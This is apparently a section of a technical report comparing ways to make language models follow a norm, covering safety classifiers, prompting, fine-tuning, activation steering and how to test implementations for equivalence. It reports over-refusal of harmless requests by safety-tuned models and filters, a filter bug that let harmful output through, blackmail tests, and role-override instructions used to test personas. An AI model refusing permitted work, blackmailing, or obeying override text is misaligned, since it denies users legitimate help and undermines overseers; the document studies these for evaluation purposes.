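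A visible version of this approach could suit the reframing norm. A classifier could read the user's message, and if the user seemed upset, the system would add the norm to the prompt before the main model started writing. The classifier would determine when the norm applies, which prompted models often judge badly, and the prompt would state what the norm requires. The user would get one coherent response with little delay.

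### Revising the filter and leaving the model alone

A developer can change a classifier without retraining the main model. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. The classifier had a wide safety margin, so it also caught requests that were very likely harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company narrowed the margin two months later by rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulting experts, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often.

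That figure counts interventions and doesn't show how many dangerous requests the new filter misses. Anthropic says only that it checked the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. But people could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results, and every change Anthropic describes was to the classifier.

Filters can become stricter just as quickly. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned in July, after a temporary withdrawal, with a new classifier that could cause more false positives. A developer could similarly change the reframing norm from "exactly one cue" to "at least one" by relabeling examples and retraining a small classifier.

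The newer kind of filter, a probe, is less separate from the main model because it works on that model's activations. A developer who replaces or retrains the model would probably need a new probe, even if the norm hadn't changed. A classifier that reads only text is easier to reuse with a new model.

Neither kind changes what the main model tends to write. An error in Anthropic's 2025 prototype let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged a response, which showed that the main model was still producing the harmful content. The model and its safeguards are also separate in a released product, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

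If the developer of the reframing model adds the missing cue whenever the classifier flags a response, a tester using the finished product will find 5 responses in 1,000 without a cue, while another company running the same weights without the classifier will find 100 in 1,000.

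## How to test whether two implementations behave alike

Before comparing two implementations, a developer has to decide whether to test each model alone or together with its safeguards. OpenAI ran its safety evaluations of GPT-5.6 without system-level safeguards to check the model's underlying behavior, but users get the model and its safeguards together. The developer should leave the filter for missing cues on to test what upset users will read, and turn it off to test what the model has learned.

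A test of the reframing norm then has six steps:

1. Fix the norm. Write down what counts as a cue, when the norm applies and how to score a refusal, with examples of responses that pass and fail.
2. Choose messages that played no part in building either implementation.
3. Sample several responses to each message from each implementation.
4. Score the responses without knowing which implementation produced them.
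5. Compare the results message by message as well as overall.
6. Test behavior that the norm doesn't mention, and have users push back over several turns.

### Messages, samples and judges

The developer should finish the first step before reading any responses. Someone who has just seen the fine-tuned model ask an upset user a thoughtful question may be tempted to count questions as cues.

It is hard to find messages that are new to both models. The fine-tuned model has an advantage on its training messages, and the prompted model has one on any messages the developer looked at while revising the prompt. Reworded copies of either don't count as new. The test messages should also be labeled by group, such as users who may have misread someone, users whose painful explanation is correct, users in danger, and people asking about trains. Otherwise the only result is an overall score, which depends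 on how many of each the developer happened to include.

Some test messages should be difficult, because two models that both follow the norms 99% of the time are hard to tell apart. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on a standard set of requests for disallowed content and on a set of long conversations designed to be harder.

Repeated sampling matters because a model can follow a norm once and break it the next time. Larsen (2025, *The Instability of Safety*) had four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answer 876 harmful requests 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens). A judge model assessed the answers, and its verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model tested. Even at temperature zero, where a model always takes the most probable token, 5% to 12% of verdicts changed, partly because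 the judge was inconsistent.

One of the models, examined more closely, was unstable on 89% of the requests about copyrighted text but on none of those about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models are unstable where the boundary of a norm is unclear. They would probably also be unstable on a message like "They cancelled my train again, when is the next one?"

In blind scoring, the judge sees the message and the response, but not the system prompt or the name of the method. This doesn't remove every bias. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judge models gave higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions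 of the questions (51% to 41%). A judge that helped write the fine-tuning examples might likewise favor the fine-tuned model, so the developer should use a different judge and have people check some of its verdicts for each method separately.

### Equal scores on different messages

Suppose a developer tests a prompted model and a fine-tuned model on 500 messages, with one response from each model per message.

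| | Fine-tuned model complies | Fine-tuned model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model complies | 410 | 40 |
| Prompted model fails | 40 | 10 |

Each model complies on 450 messages, or 90%. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the messages on which one model complies and the other fails. Each model complies on 40 messages where the other fails, so the test detects no difference in their compliance rates.

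A test with 20 messages would rarely detect a difference, so failing to find one doesn't show that two rates are equal. An equivalence test requires evidence that the difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. Here the observed difference is zero with a standard error of √80/500, or 1.8 percentage points, so its 90% confidence interval runs from −2.9 to +2.9 points. That interval lies within a margin of 5 points, so by that standard the two models are equivalent in compliance. With only 20 messages and the same rate of disagreement, the interval would extend about 15 points in each direction, too wide to support that conclusion.

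*NOLLI* (2026) used this kind of test, with a margin of 10 points, to check whether 12 models solved puzzles equally well in English and Korean. All 12 passed. McNemar's test still detected a difference for four of them, but it was never more than 4.8 points, which shows that a real difference can be too small to matter.

A developer could set a much stricter standard by requiring both models' outputs to come from the same probability distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a test for this. A fine-tuned model that reframes perfectly but writes slightly shorter sentences could fail it. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test that suits the norm better, because it compares scores for a chosen behavior and lets the tester set how much change to tolerate.

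Although the two models in the example have equal rates, they differ on 80 of the 500 messages, or 16%. They agree on the other 84%, which sounds high until we work out how often they would agree by chance. If their failures were unrelated, both would comply on 0.9 · 0.9 = 81% of messages and both would fail on 0.1 · 0.1 = 1%, for a total of 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the models achieve:

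κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11.

The two models' failures also overlap little more than chance would predict. They both fail on 10 messages, compared with about 5 if their failures were unrelated and 50 if they always matched.

Ties like this occur in practice. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared models with versions of themselves compressed to take up less memory. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy. Yet in half of those 145, more than 7% of individual answers had changed between right and wrong, and in the most extreme case 34% had.

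*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) recommends comparing successive versions of a prompt in a similar way, by counting the cases each revision fixes and the cases it breaks. The developer of the reframing model should also read the 80 messages. If 35 of the 40 messages on which only the prompted model complies are about bereavement, the fine-tuning data probably lack examples of grief.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

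To interpret the 16%, the developer needs to know how often each model's result changes when the same message is run again. Suppose the prompted model has a 90% chance of complying with every message. Two runs of this model would then differ on 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 18% of messages, so a 16% difference between methods would be no evidence that the method matters. But if each model always gives the same result for the same message, the whole 16% comes from the difference between the two models.

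Most real cases fall in between. For a given message, let a be the probability that the prompted model complies and b the probability that the fine-tuned model does. The two models disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Two samples from the prompted model disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), and two from the fine-tuned model with probability 2b(1 − b). Subtracting the average of these two self-disagreement rates from the disagreement between the models gives

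a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) − a(1 − a) − b(1 − b) = (a − b)².

The remaining disagreement is therefore the squared difference between the models' chances of complying, averaged over all messages. Suppose the prompted model disagrees with itself on 14% of messages and the fine-tuned model on 10%. Subtracting their average, 12%, from the original 16% leaves 4 percentage points. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so on a typical message one model is about 20 percentage points more likely to comply than the other. If each model disagreed with itself on 16% of messages, no disagreement would remain, and each would have a kappa of 0.11 even with itself.

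Two samples per message are enough to estimate this average, but identifying which messages the models treat differently requires more. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 2,000 exam questions, sampling ten answers per question from each model. The ten-answer comparison found a reliable change on 425 questions. A comparison using one answer from each model missed 179 of these (42%), and 83 of the 329 changes it reported were noise.

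The overall score rose by 1.6 points, but this average hid reliable improvement on 11.0% of questions and reliable decline on 10.3%. Ten samples are not always enough to distinguish declines from chance. For a second pair of models, Cacioli found no more declines than shuffling the version labels could produce.

Training has random elements too, such as the order of the examples. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned an older model, RoBERTa-large, five times on each of 13 tasks, changing only the random seed. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, accuracy stayed close to 85%, but pairs of models disagreed on about 5% of the questions on average. On a harder task with little training data, they disagreed on about 32%.

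A developer who compares one fine-tuned model with one prompted model can draw conclusions only about that pair. To compare fine-tuning and prompting in general, the developer would have to train several models on the same examples and write several versions of the prompt. The method matters if fine-tuned models disagree with prompted models more than the models within each group disagree with each other.

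### Underspecification

Models that agree on one set of messages can still behave differently on another. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data that resembles the training data. An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, then determines which of these models the developer gets.

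In one study, researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. All had about 76% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2.4 points. Pairs of classifiers disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images and on 51% of a harder set that showed familiar objects in unusual settings. Part of this increase is unsurprising, because accuracy on the harder set was only 26% and two classifiers that are both wrong can give different answers. But some classifiers were better at the harder set than others, by more than chance would explain.

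The same team found a similar pattern in BERT. They produced 100 versions that were 96.0% to 96.5% accurate at working out whom a pronoun referred to. On sentences designed to reveal stereotypes, the correlation between a version's choices and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The accuracy scores barely predicted which versions relied most on stereotypes.

Recent evidence for language models is mixed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token probabilities differed between models trained identically except for the random seed. Larger models became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did, so scale may reduce these differences. However, the models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, and a norm is most likely to go wrong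 in rare situations.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examined which exam questions a model starts to get right or wrong when irrelevant text comes before them. The affected questions were almost unrelated between models from different families. The same was true of one Gemma model before and after the training that turned it into an assistant (correlation 0.01). A fine-tuned model may therefore have different weak points from the original model, which is the one a developer would prompt instead of fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 scored nearly the same on blackmail tests but differed in unfamiliar situations, which shows more directly that equal scores can mislead.

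To test the reframing norm, the developer needs messages that draw different responses depending on which rule a model has learned. "Offer another plausible explanation" and "make excuses for the other person" produce the same response to the woman whose manager rewrote her report, but different responses to a user who writes, "My brother emptied my savings account, but he's been under a lot of stress, so I suppose it's my fault for being upset." A model that has learned to make excuses will accept the stress as an excuse, while one that has learned the intended norm might point out that the brother's stress doesn't make the user's anger unreasonable.

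### Side effects and pushback

Cross-specification analysis can detect side effects, but only on norms the developer thought to test. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for side effects the developer didn't anticipate. Two models respond to the same prompts, and a third model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes a difference between them. A judge model then scores new responses on how well they fit each side of the proposed difference, without being told which model wrote them. The researchers keep the difference only if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of differences tested.

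They tried this on a Llama 3 model after editing ten facts in its weights, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model began to describe entertainers as political figures with ties to Albania or the Soviet Union, and it was more willing to justify deception. A standard benchmark of yes-or-no questions showed almost no change.

The method finds only differences that show up in responses to the chosen prompts. Pope and colleagues also tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of 135 proposed differences held up on prompts about personality and values, but about 10 of 50 did on prompts about people and other named subjects. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on very short survey answers from the game show *Family Feud* changed how well a model could express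 empathy, write stories and tell jokes. A developer comparing reframing models should therefore include prompts for creative writing, factual questions and ordinary conversation.

Pushing back on a model's answer can also reveal differences that a single response doesn't. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), five models' accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 points when an expert disagreed with their first answers. In three of the models, 80% to 84% of the changed answers had been correct at first, compared with 55% in the open-weight models. Part of that gap arises because a more accurate model starts with more correct answers.

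A model is sometimes right to give up a reframe, so the test needs two kinds of pushback. In one conversation, the woman only repeats that her manager thinks she is useless. In another, she adds that her manager said so in front of the team. A good model would keep treating its explanation as possible in the first conversation and drop it in the second. Both implementations should receive the same prewritten user messages, because a simulated user who reacts to each response would soon make the two conversations differ.

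### OpenAI's Model Spec Evals

OpenAI has published a large test that doesn't depend on how a model was trained. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Models helped write the prompts, and at least one researcher reviewed each one. Each prompt has a short rubric that defines compliance in that case.

The model under test writes a response. GPT-5 Thinking then reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the response from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the median is the final score. A 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

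| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The scores date from March 2026, before OpenAI released its GPT-6 models and rewrote the Spec. Guo and Wolfe attribute part of the improvement to changes OpenAI made to the Spec after training the older models, and the rest to progress in alignment. They caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur. The set averages fewer than three prompts per clause, and most describe simple, everyday situations in text. It leaves out images, agents and deliberate attempts to trick the model.

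The top scorer, GPT-5 Thinking, is also the grader. Its two-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking, about 12 prompts, is small enough to be chance. Goel and colleagues' findings about judges suggest it could also reflect the grader's bias toward responses like its own. The 17-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking is much too large to be chance.

*SpecEval* (2025) used a similar approach on 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* calls results like these behavioral evidence, as distinct from process evidence about what a developer did. Behavioral evidence can show that GPT-5 Thinking follows a norm more often than GPT-4o, but not whether the training method is the reason, because the two models differ in many other ways. To find out, a developer would have to start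 from one model and change only the implementation.

### The judge's reading of the norm

Guo and Wolfe write that the Spec should "theoretically" be enough for the grader, but that rubrics made its verdicts more accurate. In one prompt, a developer sets up a bot that must always answer with a single haiku, and a user asks it for three romantic haikus to choose from. A grader given only the Spec has to decide whether the developer's rule or the user's request takes priority. The rubric settles this by specifying that any answer other than one haiku breaks the norm.

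To check the rubrics, the researchers wrote sample responses, had people label them and compared the labels with the grader's verdicts. When these differed, the researchers considered whether the cause was a mistake in the rubric, a misreading by the grader or a labeling error by the person. So in practice, a compliance score measures how well a response fits one reading of the norm. The researchers also see rubrics as a way to find where their models already read the Spec as intended without help.

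The three judge models in the study by Zhang and colleagues applied OpenAI's Spec quite differently when they had no rubrics. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 responses as problematic, while o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Each pair agreed on only 68% to 77% of responses. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet passed a response that gave an educational example of how a bank might assess loans, but o3 failed it because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the Spec rather than to oversights.

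Random mistakes by a judge make two implementations look less alike than they are. If a judge gets 5% of verdicts wrong at random, two models that always comply on the same messages will appear to disagree on 2 · 0.05 · 0.95 = 9.5% of them. Comparing each model with itself corrects for this, because the judge makes the same kind of mistakes in that comparison.

That comparison can't correct for a judge that consistently reads the norm one way. Suppose the prompted model gives another explanation in 450 of 500 responses. The fine-tuned model gives one in 350 and, in another 100, asks a question that invites one. Both models comply 90% of the time if the rubric accepts those questions, but requiring an explanation lowers the fine-tuned model's score to 70% and leaves the prompted model's at 90%.

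## What side-by-side experiments found

Several research teams have applied two or more methods to the same target and compared the resulting behavior. Most targets were personalities, emotions or writing styles, and most models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The teams disagree about whether prompting or training works better, largely because they measured different things.

### Activation steering

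Many of these comparisons include activation steering, a method outside the five main implementations. It changes a model's internal state while the model generates text, without changing its weights or prompt. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer it has a hidden state for every token, which is a long list of numbers.

To build a steering vector, a developer collects responses that show a behavior and responses that don't. The developer averages the hidden states of each group at one layer and subtracts the second average from the first. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, write the next step as

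h′ = h + β · v/‖v‖,

where h is the hidden state, v is the steering vector, ‖v‖ is its length and β sets the strength. The changed state h′ then passes through the remaining layers as usual.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, averaging (4, 7) in responses with a reframing cue and (1, 3) in responses without one. The steering vector would be the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. With β = 10, steering would rescale it to length 10 and add (6, 8) at every token. The vector also includes any other average difference between the two groups. If the responses with cues are more cheerful, steering toward reframing will also make the model more cheerful.

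In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), researchers steered OLMo 3 7B toward refusing harmful requests by changing only the last token before its response. The model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. Steering only the opening of a response kept most of the effect and did less damage to the model's general abilities than steering the whole response.

Prompts and steering both change a model's hidden states, so researchers can compare the two methods by looking at those changes. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same responses through a model with and without a prompt for a trait such as sycophancy, and subtracted one set of states from the other. The prompt strongly affected some tokens and had little effect on others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same change to every token.

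They then trained a form of steering that varies its strength from token to token to copy the prompt's effect. They tested it for sycophancy on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. From the tenth layer on, the steering produced hidden states closer to the prompted model's than a paraphrase of the prompt did.

The copy did less well on formatting rules. Gemma 2 9B followed them 85.7% of the time when prompted and 71.3% of the time with the copy, partly because the copy could not receive details such as the number of sections a user wanted.

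### Open Character Training

Anthropic and OpenAI train their assistants to have a certain character, but neither publishes the full procedure. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built an open version and compared it with system prompts and activation steering. They used three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and 11 personas, among them sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones. The training has three stages:

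1. Write a constitution. The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona. One for the humorous persona begins, "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. Distill the behavior. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, responds to a set of messages with the constitution in its system prompt. The student model responds to the same messages without it. Direct preference optimization then makes the student favor the teacher's responses over its own.
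3. Add introspection. The student writes 10,000 texts about its own character, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers fine-tune it on all of these.

The second stage resembles context distillation, except that the teacher is a different model and the student's own responses are used as examples of what to avoid.

The researchers tested how well the personas lasted by adding instructions to drop the role to 500 ordinary messages. One instruction was to ignore role-play and respond in a way that felt true to the model's "real identity". A classifier then predicted which persona each response expressed. Prompted models often reverted to the style of a generic helpful assistant. Steering preserved the personas on Llama and Gemma but was unreliable on Qwen. The trained models kept their personas best on average, and those that went through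 all three stages did better than those that skipped introspection.

In another test, the original model answered a message in its usual style, and a trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when every guess is right, was 0.66 to 0.84 for models without introspection and 0.86 to 0.95 for models with it.

When told to drop its role, a prompted model has two conflicting instructions and may follow the newer one. A trained model has no role to drop, because the persona has become its normal way of responding. If a user told a reframing chatbot to "just talk normally", a prompted model would probably stop offering cues and a trained one would probably carry on. The trained model does better if the norm is a firm rule, but not if it is a default that users may switch off.

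The researchers also had a judge model choose the more coherent of two responses. The table shows how often it chose the fully trained model's response.

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steered model | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Trained model without introspection | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The 56.5% for Gemma is too close to 50% to show a difference. The researchers had the impression that Gemma exaggerated its personas less than the other two models when prompted. Steering sometimes failed badly. When Llama was steered toward sarcasm and asked whether vaccines are a way for doctors to make money, part of its answer was a long chain of hyphenated words in capitals.

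These win rates may overstate how well the trained models did. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also their teacher model, and it may have the bias that Goel and colleagues found toward models similar to itself.

The most relevant result for norms is that the three models chose more similar traits after training on the loving constitution. The researchers repeatedly offered each model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without naming it. A judge worked out which trait the model had chosen, and the researchers ranked the traits by how often they won. The average correlation between the three models' rankings, where 1 means the same order, rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after.

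This is evidence that one text can produce similar behavior in different models when the training method stays the same. But all three students learned from one teacher, GLM, so they may have converged on its interpretation of the constitution. Training with several teachers would show how much of the agreement comes from the text.

The side effects, however, differed between models. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the loving constitution lowered Qwen's score from 54.7% to 47.4%. Llama's score hardly changed, and Gemma's rose from 43.9% to 46.6%.

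### Emotions and personality in PsySET

Banayeeanzade and colleagues ranked prompting much higher. Their benchmark, PsySET, tests how well different methods give a model an emotion, such as joy or anger, or a personality trait, such as extraversion. In the open-ended tasks for emotions, the model described its feelings, made up a memory or completed an ambiguous story, and GPT-4o labeled the emotion in the text. In the self-report task, the model picked its current emotion from a list. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, and a few-shot prompt adds examples of the emotion.

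| Method | Open-ended tasks | Self-report | Coherence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 87.3% | 100% | 4.3 |
| Zero-shot prompt | 77.5% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Steering at two middle layers | 74.6% | 98.6% | 3.8 |
| Strong steering at all layers | 92.4% | 33.8% | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.3 |
| Direct preference optimization | 57.8% | 34.0% | 3.8 |

Strong steering at all layers scores highest for the target emotion on open-ended tasks, but the text is barely coherent. A developer who measured only that score would choose the worst chatbot in the table.

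The fine-tuned model expressed the right emotion in about three-quarters of its texts but picked it from the list less than half the time. Its training data were everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, so it may have learned to sound angry without learning to call itself angry. For extraversion, by contrast, models trained either way did well on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire but worse on tests of behavior and writing style. A model's answers about itself can therefore understate or overstate its behavior.

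The comparison isn't fully controlled because the few-shot prompt, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization each used a different dataset. Some of the differences in their results may therefore come from the examples rather than the method.

Prompts gave less control over intensity than β did. Adding "slightly" or "intensely" to the prompt made little difference to how often the model expressed the emotion, while raising β increased it smoothly. Adjusting β would therefore help a developer who wanted more or less reframing. But a developer who wanted exactly one cue could ask for that in a prompt and couldn't specify it with β.

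Some side effects appeared under both steering and prompting. Steering Llama toward joy made it easier to jailbreak and less likely to refuse restricted requests, and prompting it to be joyful also weakened its safety. Both methods worsened its ethical judgments. These effects seem to come with the emotion, however the developer produces it. If reframing makes a model more cheerful, a developer should check its refusals whether the norm is in the prompt or a steering vector.

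The paper reports other side effects that each appeared under only one method. Fine-tuning for neuroticism made the model easier to jailbreak, steering toward agreeableness made it agree with more stereotypes, and prompting for openness made it more careful about privacy. The paper does not always separate shared effects from method-specific ones clearly. It describes joy's effect on safety as shared by both methods but later lists it among the method-specific failures.

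### Why the two studies rank prompting differently

PsySET measures whether a model expresses a trait when the developer asks for it, and its tests don't include an instruction to stop. A prompt does well under these conditions because the instruction is in the input. Maiya and colleagues measured whether the trait survives an instruction to abandon it, which is where a prompt is weakest. Both results can be true of the same model, and both studies used Llama 3.1 8B.

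Suppose a prompted model offers a good reframe to 95% of upset users who haven't told it to be itself, but only 20% of those who have. A trained model does so for 80% and 75% of the same groups. If p is the share of upset users who give that instruction, the overall rates in percent are 95 − 75p for the prompted model and 80 − 5p for the trained one. The prompted model therefore follows the norm more often when p is below about 21%, and the trained model does when p is higher. A developer who knows p can choose between them, but can't do so from the wording of the norm alone.

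The training also differed. Banayeeanzade and colleagues fine-tuned on one set of emotional sentences, while Maiya and colleagues used pairs of responses based on a written constitution, followed by 12,000 introspective texts. Both studies call their method fine-tuning, but a weak result for the first kind is little evidence about the second.

The coherence results also seem to conflict. In PsySET, few-shot prompting and supervised fine-tuning have the same average score, 4.3 out of 5, while the judge in the other study preferred trained Llama to prompted Llama 89% of the time. This may partly be because a head-to-head comparison counts a slight advantage as a full win. The studies also target different traits, and a prompted model has more ways to exaggerate a sarcastic or poetic persona than a single emotion.

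### Vague and exact targets

The best method also depends on which behavior the norm requires. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared prompting with steering on 50 behaviors, again with Llama 3.1 8B. They planned to include fine-tuning but reported no results for it. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the target behavior.

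| Type of behavior | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply the facts needed to play Marie Curie. Steered answers also scored much lower than prompted ones, averaging 44.0 versus about 80 for relevance to the user's question and 49.3 versus about 88 for coherence. Bas and Novak steered at only one layer, so better tuning might have narrowed these gaps.

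By this account, steering might make a model more inclined to look for other explanations, but steering would be worse at connecting an explanation to the specifics of a case, such as a manager rewriting someone's report the night before a meeting. A low relevance score would be especially bad here, because a slogan about setbacks is an irrelevant reframe.

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of target at three levels of detail. The first level specifies what to express, such as autonomy. The second specifies how to express it, for instance by describing decisions as the person's own. The third specifies exact wording, such as the term "self-authored". The table gives scores out of 4 for personality targets on Gemma 2 9B. Each score combines how well the response met the target, how fluent it was, and how well it followed the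 user's instruction.

| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Steering with average differences | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Steering with a trained vector | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

A developer could use any of the three methods for the first two levels, but the simpler kind of steering almost never worked for the third.

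The reframing norm has the same three levels: "help people see other sides of a situation," "offer another explanation of what happened," and "include the words 'another way to look at it.'" Exact wording is the easiest to check, but a developer who rewrites a norm in that form also rules out at least one way of implementing it.

### New tasks and languages

Steering can also fail when the task changes. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing styles from answers to short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. They applied the vectors to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as the models wrote summaries and emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person writing and headers transferred badly on both models, while the tweet style became stronger.

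Different judge models scored the short answers and the longer texts, so part of the change may come from the scoring. The researchers suggest that a vector captures both the style and the task it was built from. A reframing vector derived from replies to upset users might therefore do little when someone asks for help writing an email to their manager.

Vectors also interfered with each other. With two at once, average expression of the styles fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the combination method. With four, most combinations showed little or no trace of the intended styles. Prompted models also fail to follow some norms when the list is long, but they can usually follow more than four.

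The broadest comparison is Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, which covers 23 methods, including prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. The researchers used each method to try to make the model's responses express a given concept, and measured 15 outcomes. They also tested whether the effect carried over from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B. The first two columns compare the model with its unmodified version in English, on a scale from 0 to 2. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

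| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Overall effect kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 100% |
| One fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 92% |
| Full supervised fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 68% |
| Steering that varies by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 92% |

In English, full fine-tuning produced more of the target concept than either prompt did, but it kept only two-thirds of its overall effect in the other languages. A developer who tested only in English could easily choose it as the best way to make a model follow the norm. The fine-tuning row covers only 13 concepts, compared with 50 in the other rows, because training was expensive.

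Relevance also fell 0.19 more with the fixed template than with the tailored prompt, the same as the gap between the tailored prompt and LoRA. Prompting is therefore too broad a category to have one score, and a study that tests a single careless prompt can make any kind of training look better than it is.

Heyman and Vandeputte designed the steering method in the last row to copy prompts. On an earlier benchmark that scored only the target concept, fluency and relevance, it scored 1.12 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.08 for prompting. When Yang and colleagues also measured eleven side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals, no steering method had a stronger effect than the tailored prompt without causing more damage overall.

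*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering toward each of 67 behaviors affected the others in three models. Steering toward one behavior sometimes strengthened a second, while steering toward the second weakened the first. So steering toward reframing could produce more advice to forgive even if steering toward forgiveness produced less reframing. The researchers could often predict the direction of a side effect before steering, and a developer could use such predictions to choose which behaviors to test first.

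### Tone of voice and safety

Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting in one commercial study. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, wanted models for voice assistants to answer in a natural, conversational tone. With a prompt alone, 23% to 46% of responses from three small models passed their test. After fine-tuning on 9,000 examples, about 97% passed. The two OpenAI models reached about 90% with only 100 examples.

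The test was a readability formula that rewards short words and short sentences, with a pass mark of 60. The fine-tuned models were trained on thousands of answers that the researchers had selected with the same formula, keeping only those that scored at least 75, while the prompted models were told only to score above 60. The fine-tuned models' system prompt also still included a short instruction to be conversational, so the study compares prompting alone with prompting plus training.

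One pair of answers shows that the score measures the norm only loosely. Asked about a tool that tests and releases software automatically, the prompted GPT-4.1 mini gave three short, clear sentences and scored 43. The fine-tuned version called the tool "pretty handy" and scored 75. Many people would be happy to hear either answer read aloud. Restack, the study's sponsor, sells software for running custom models, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

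In a small informal experiment, safety prompts worked better overall than safety tuning. The experiment used two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models, one of which had extra safety training. With a suitable system prompt, the ordinary model refused toxic requests almost as often as the safety-tuned one (within 5%) and refused far fewer harmless requests. The safety-tuned model refused 98% to 100% of a set of harmless requests that sounded risky.

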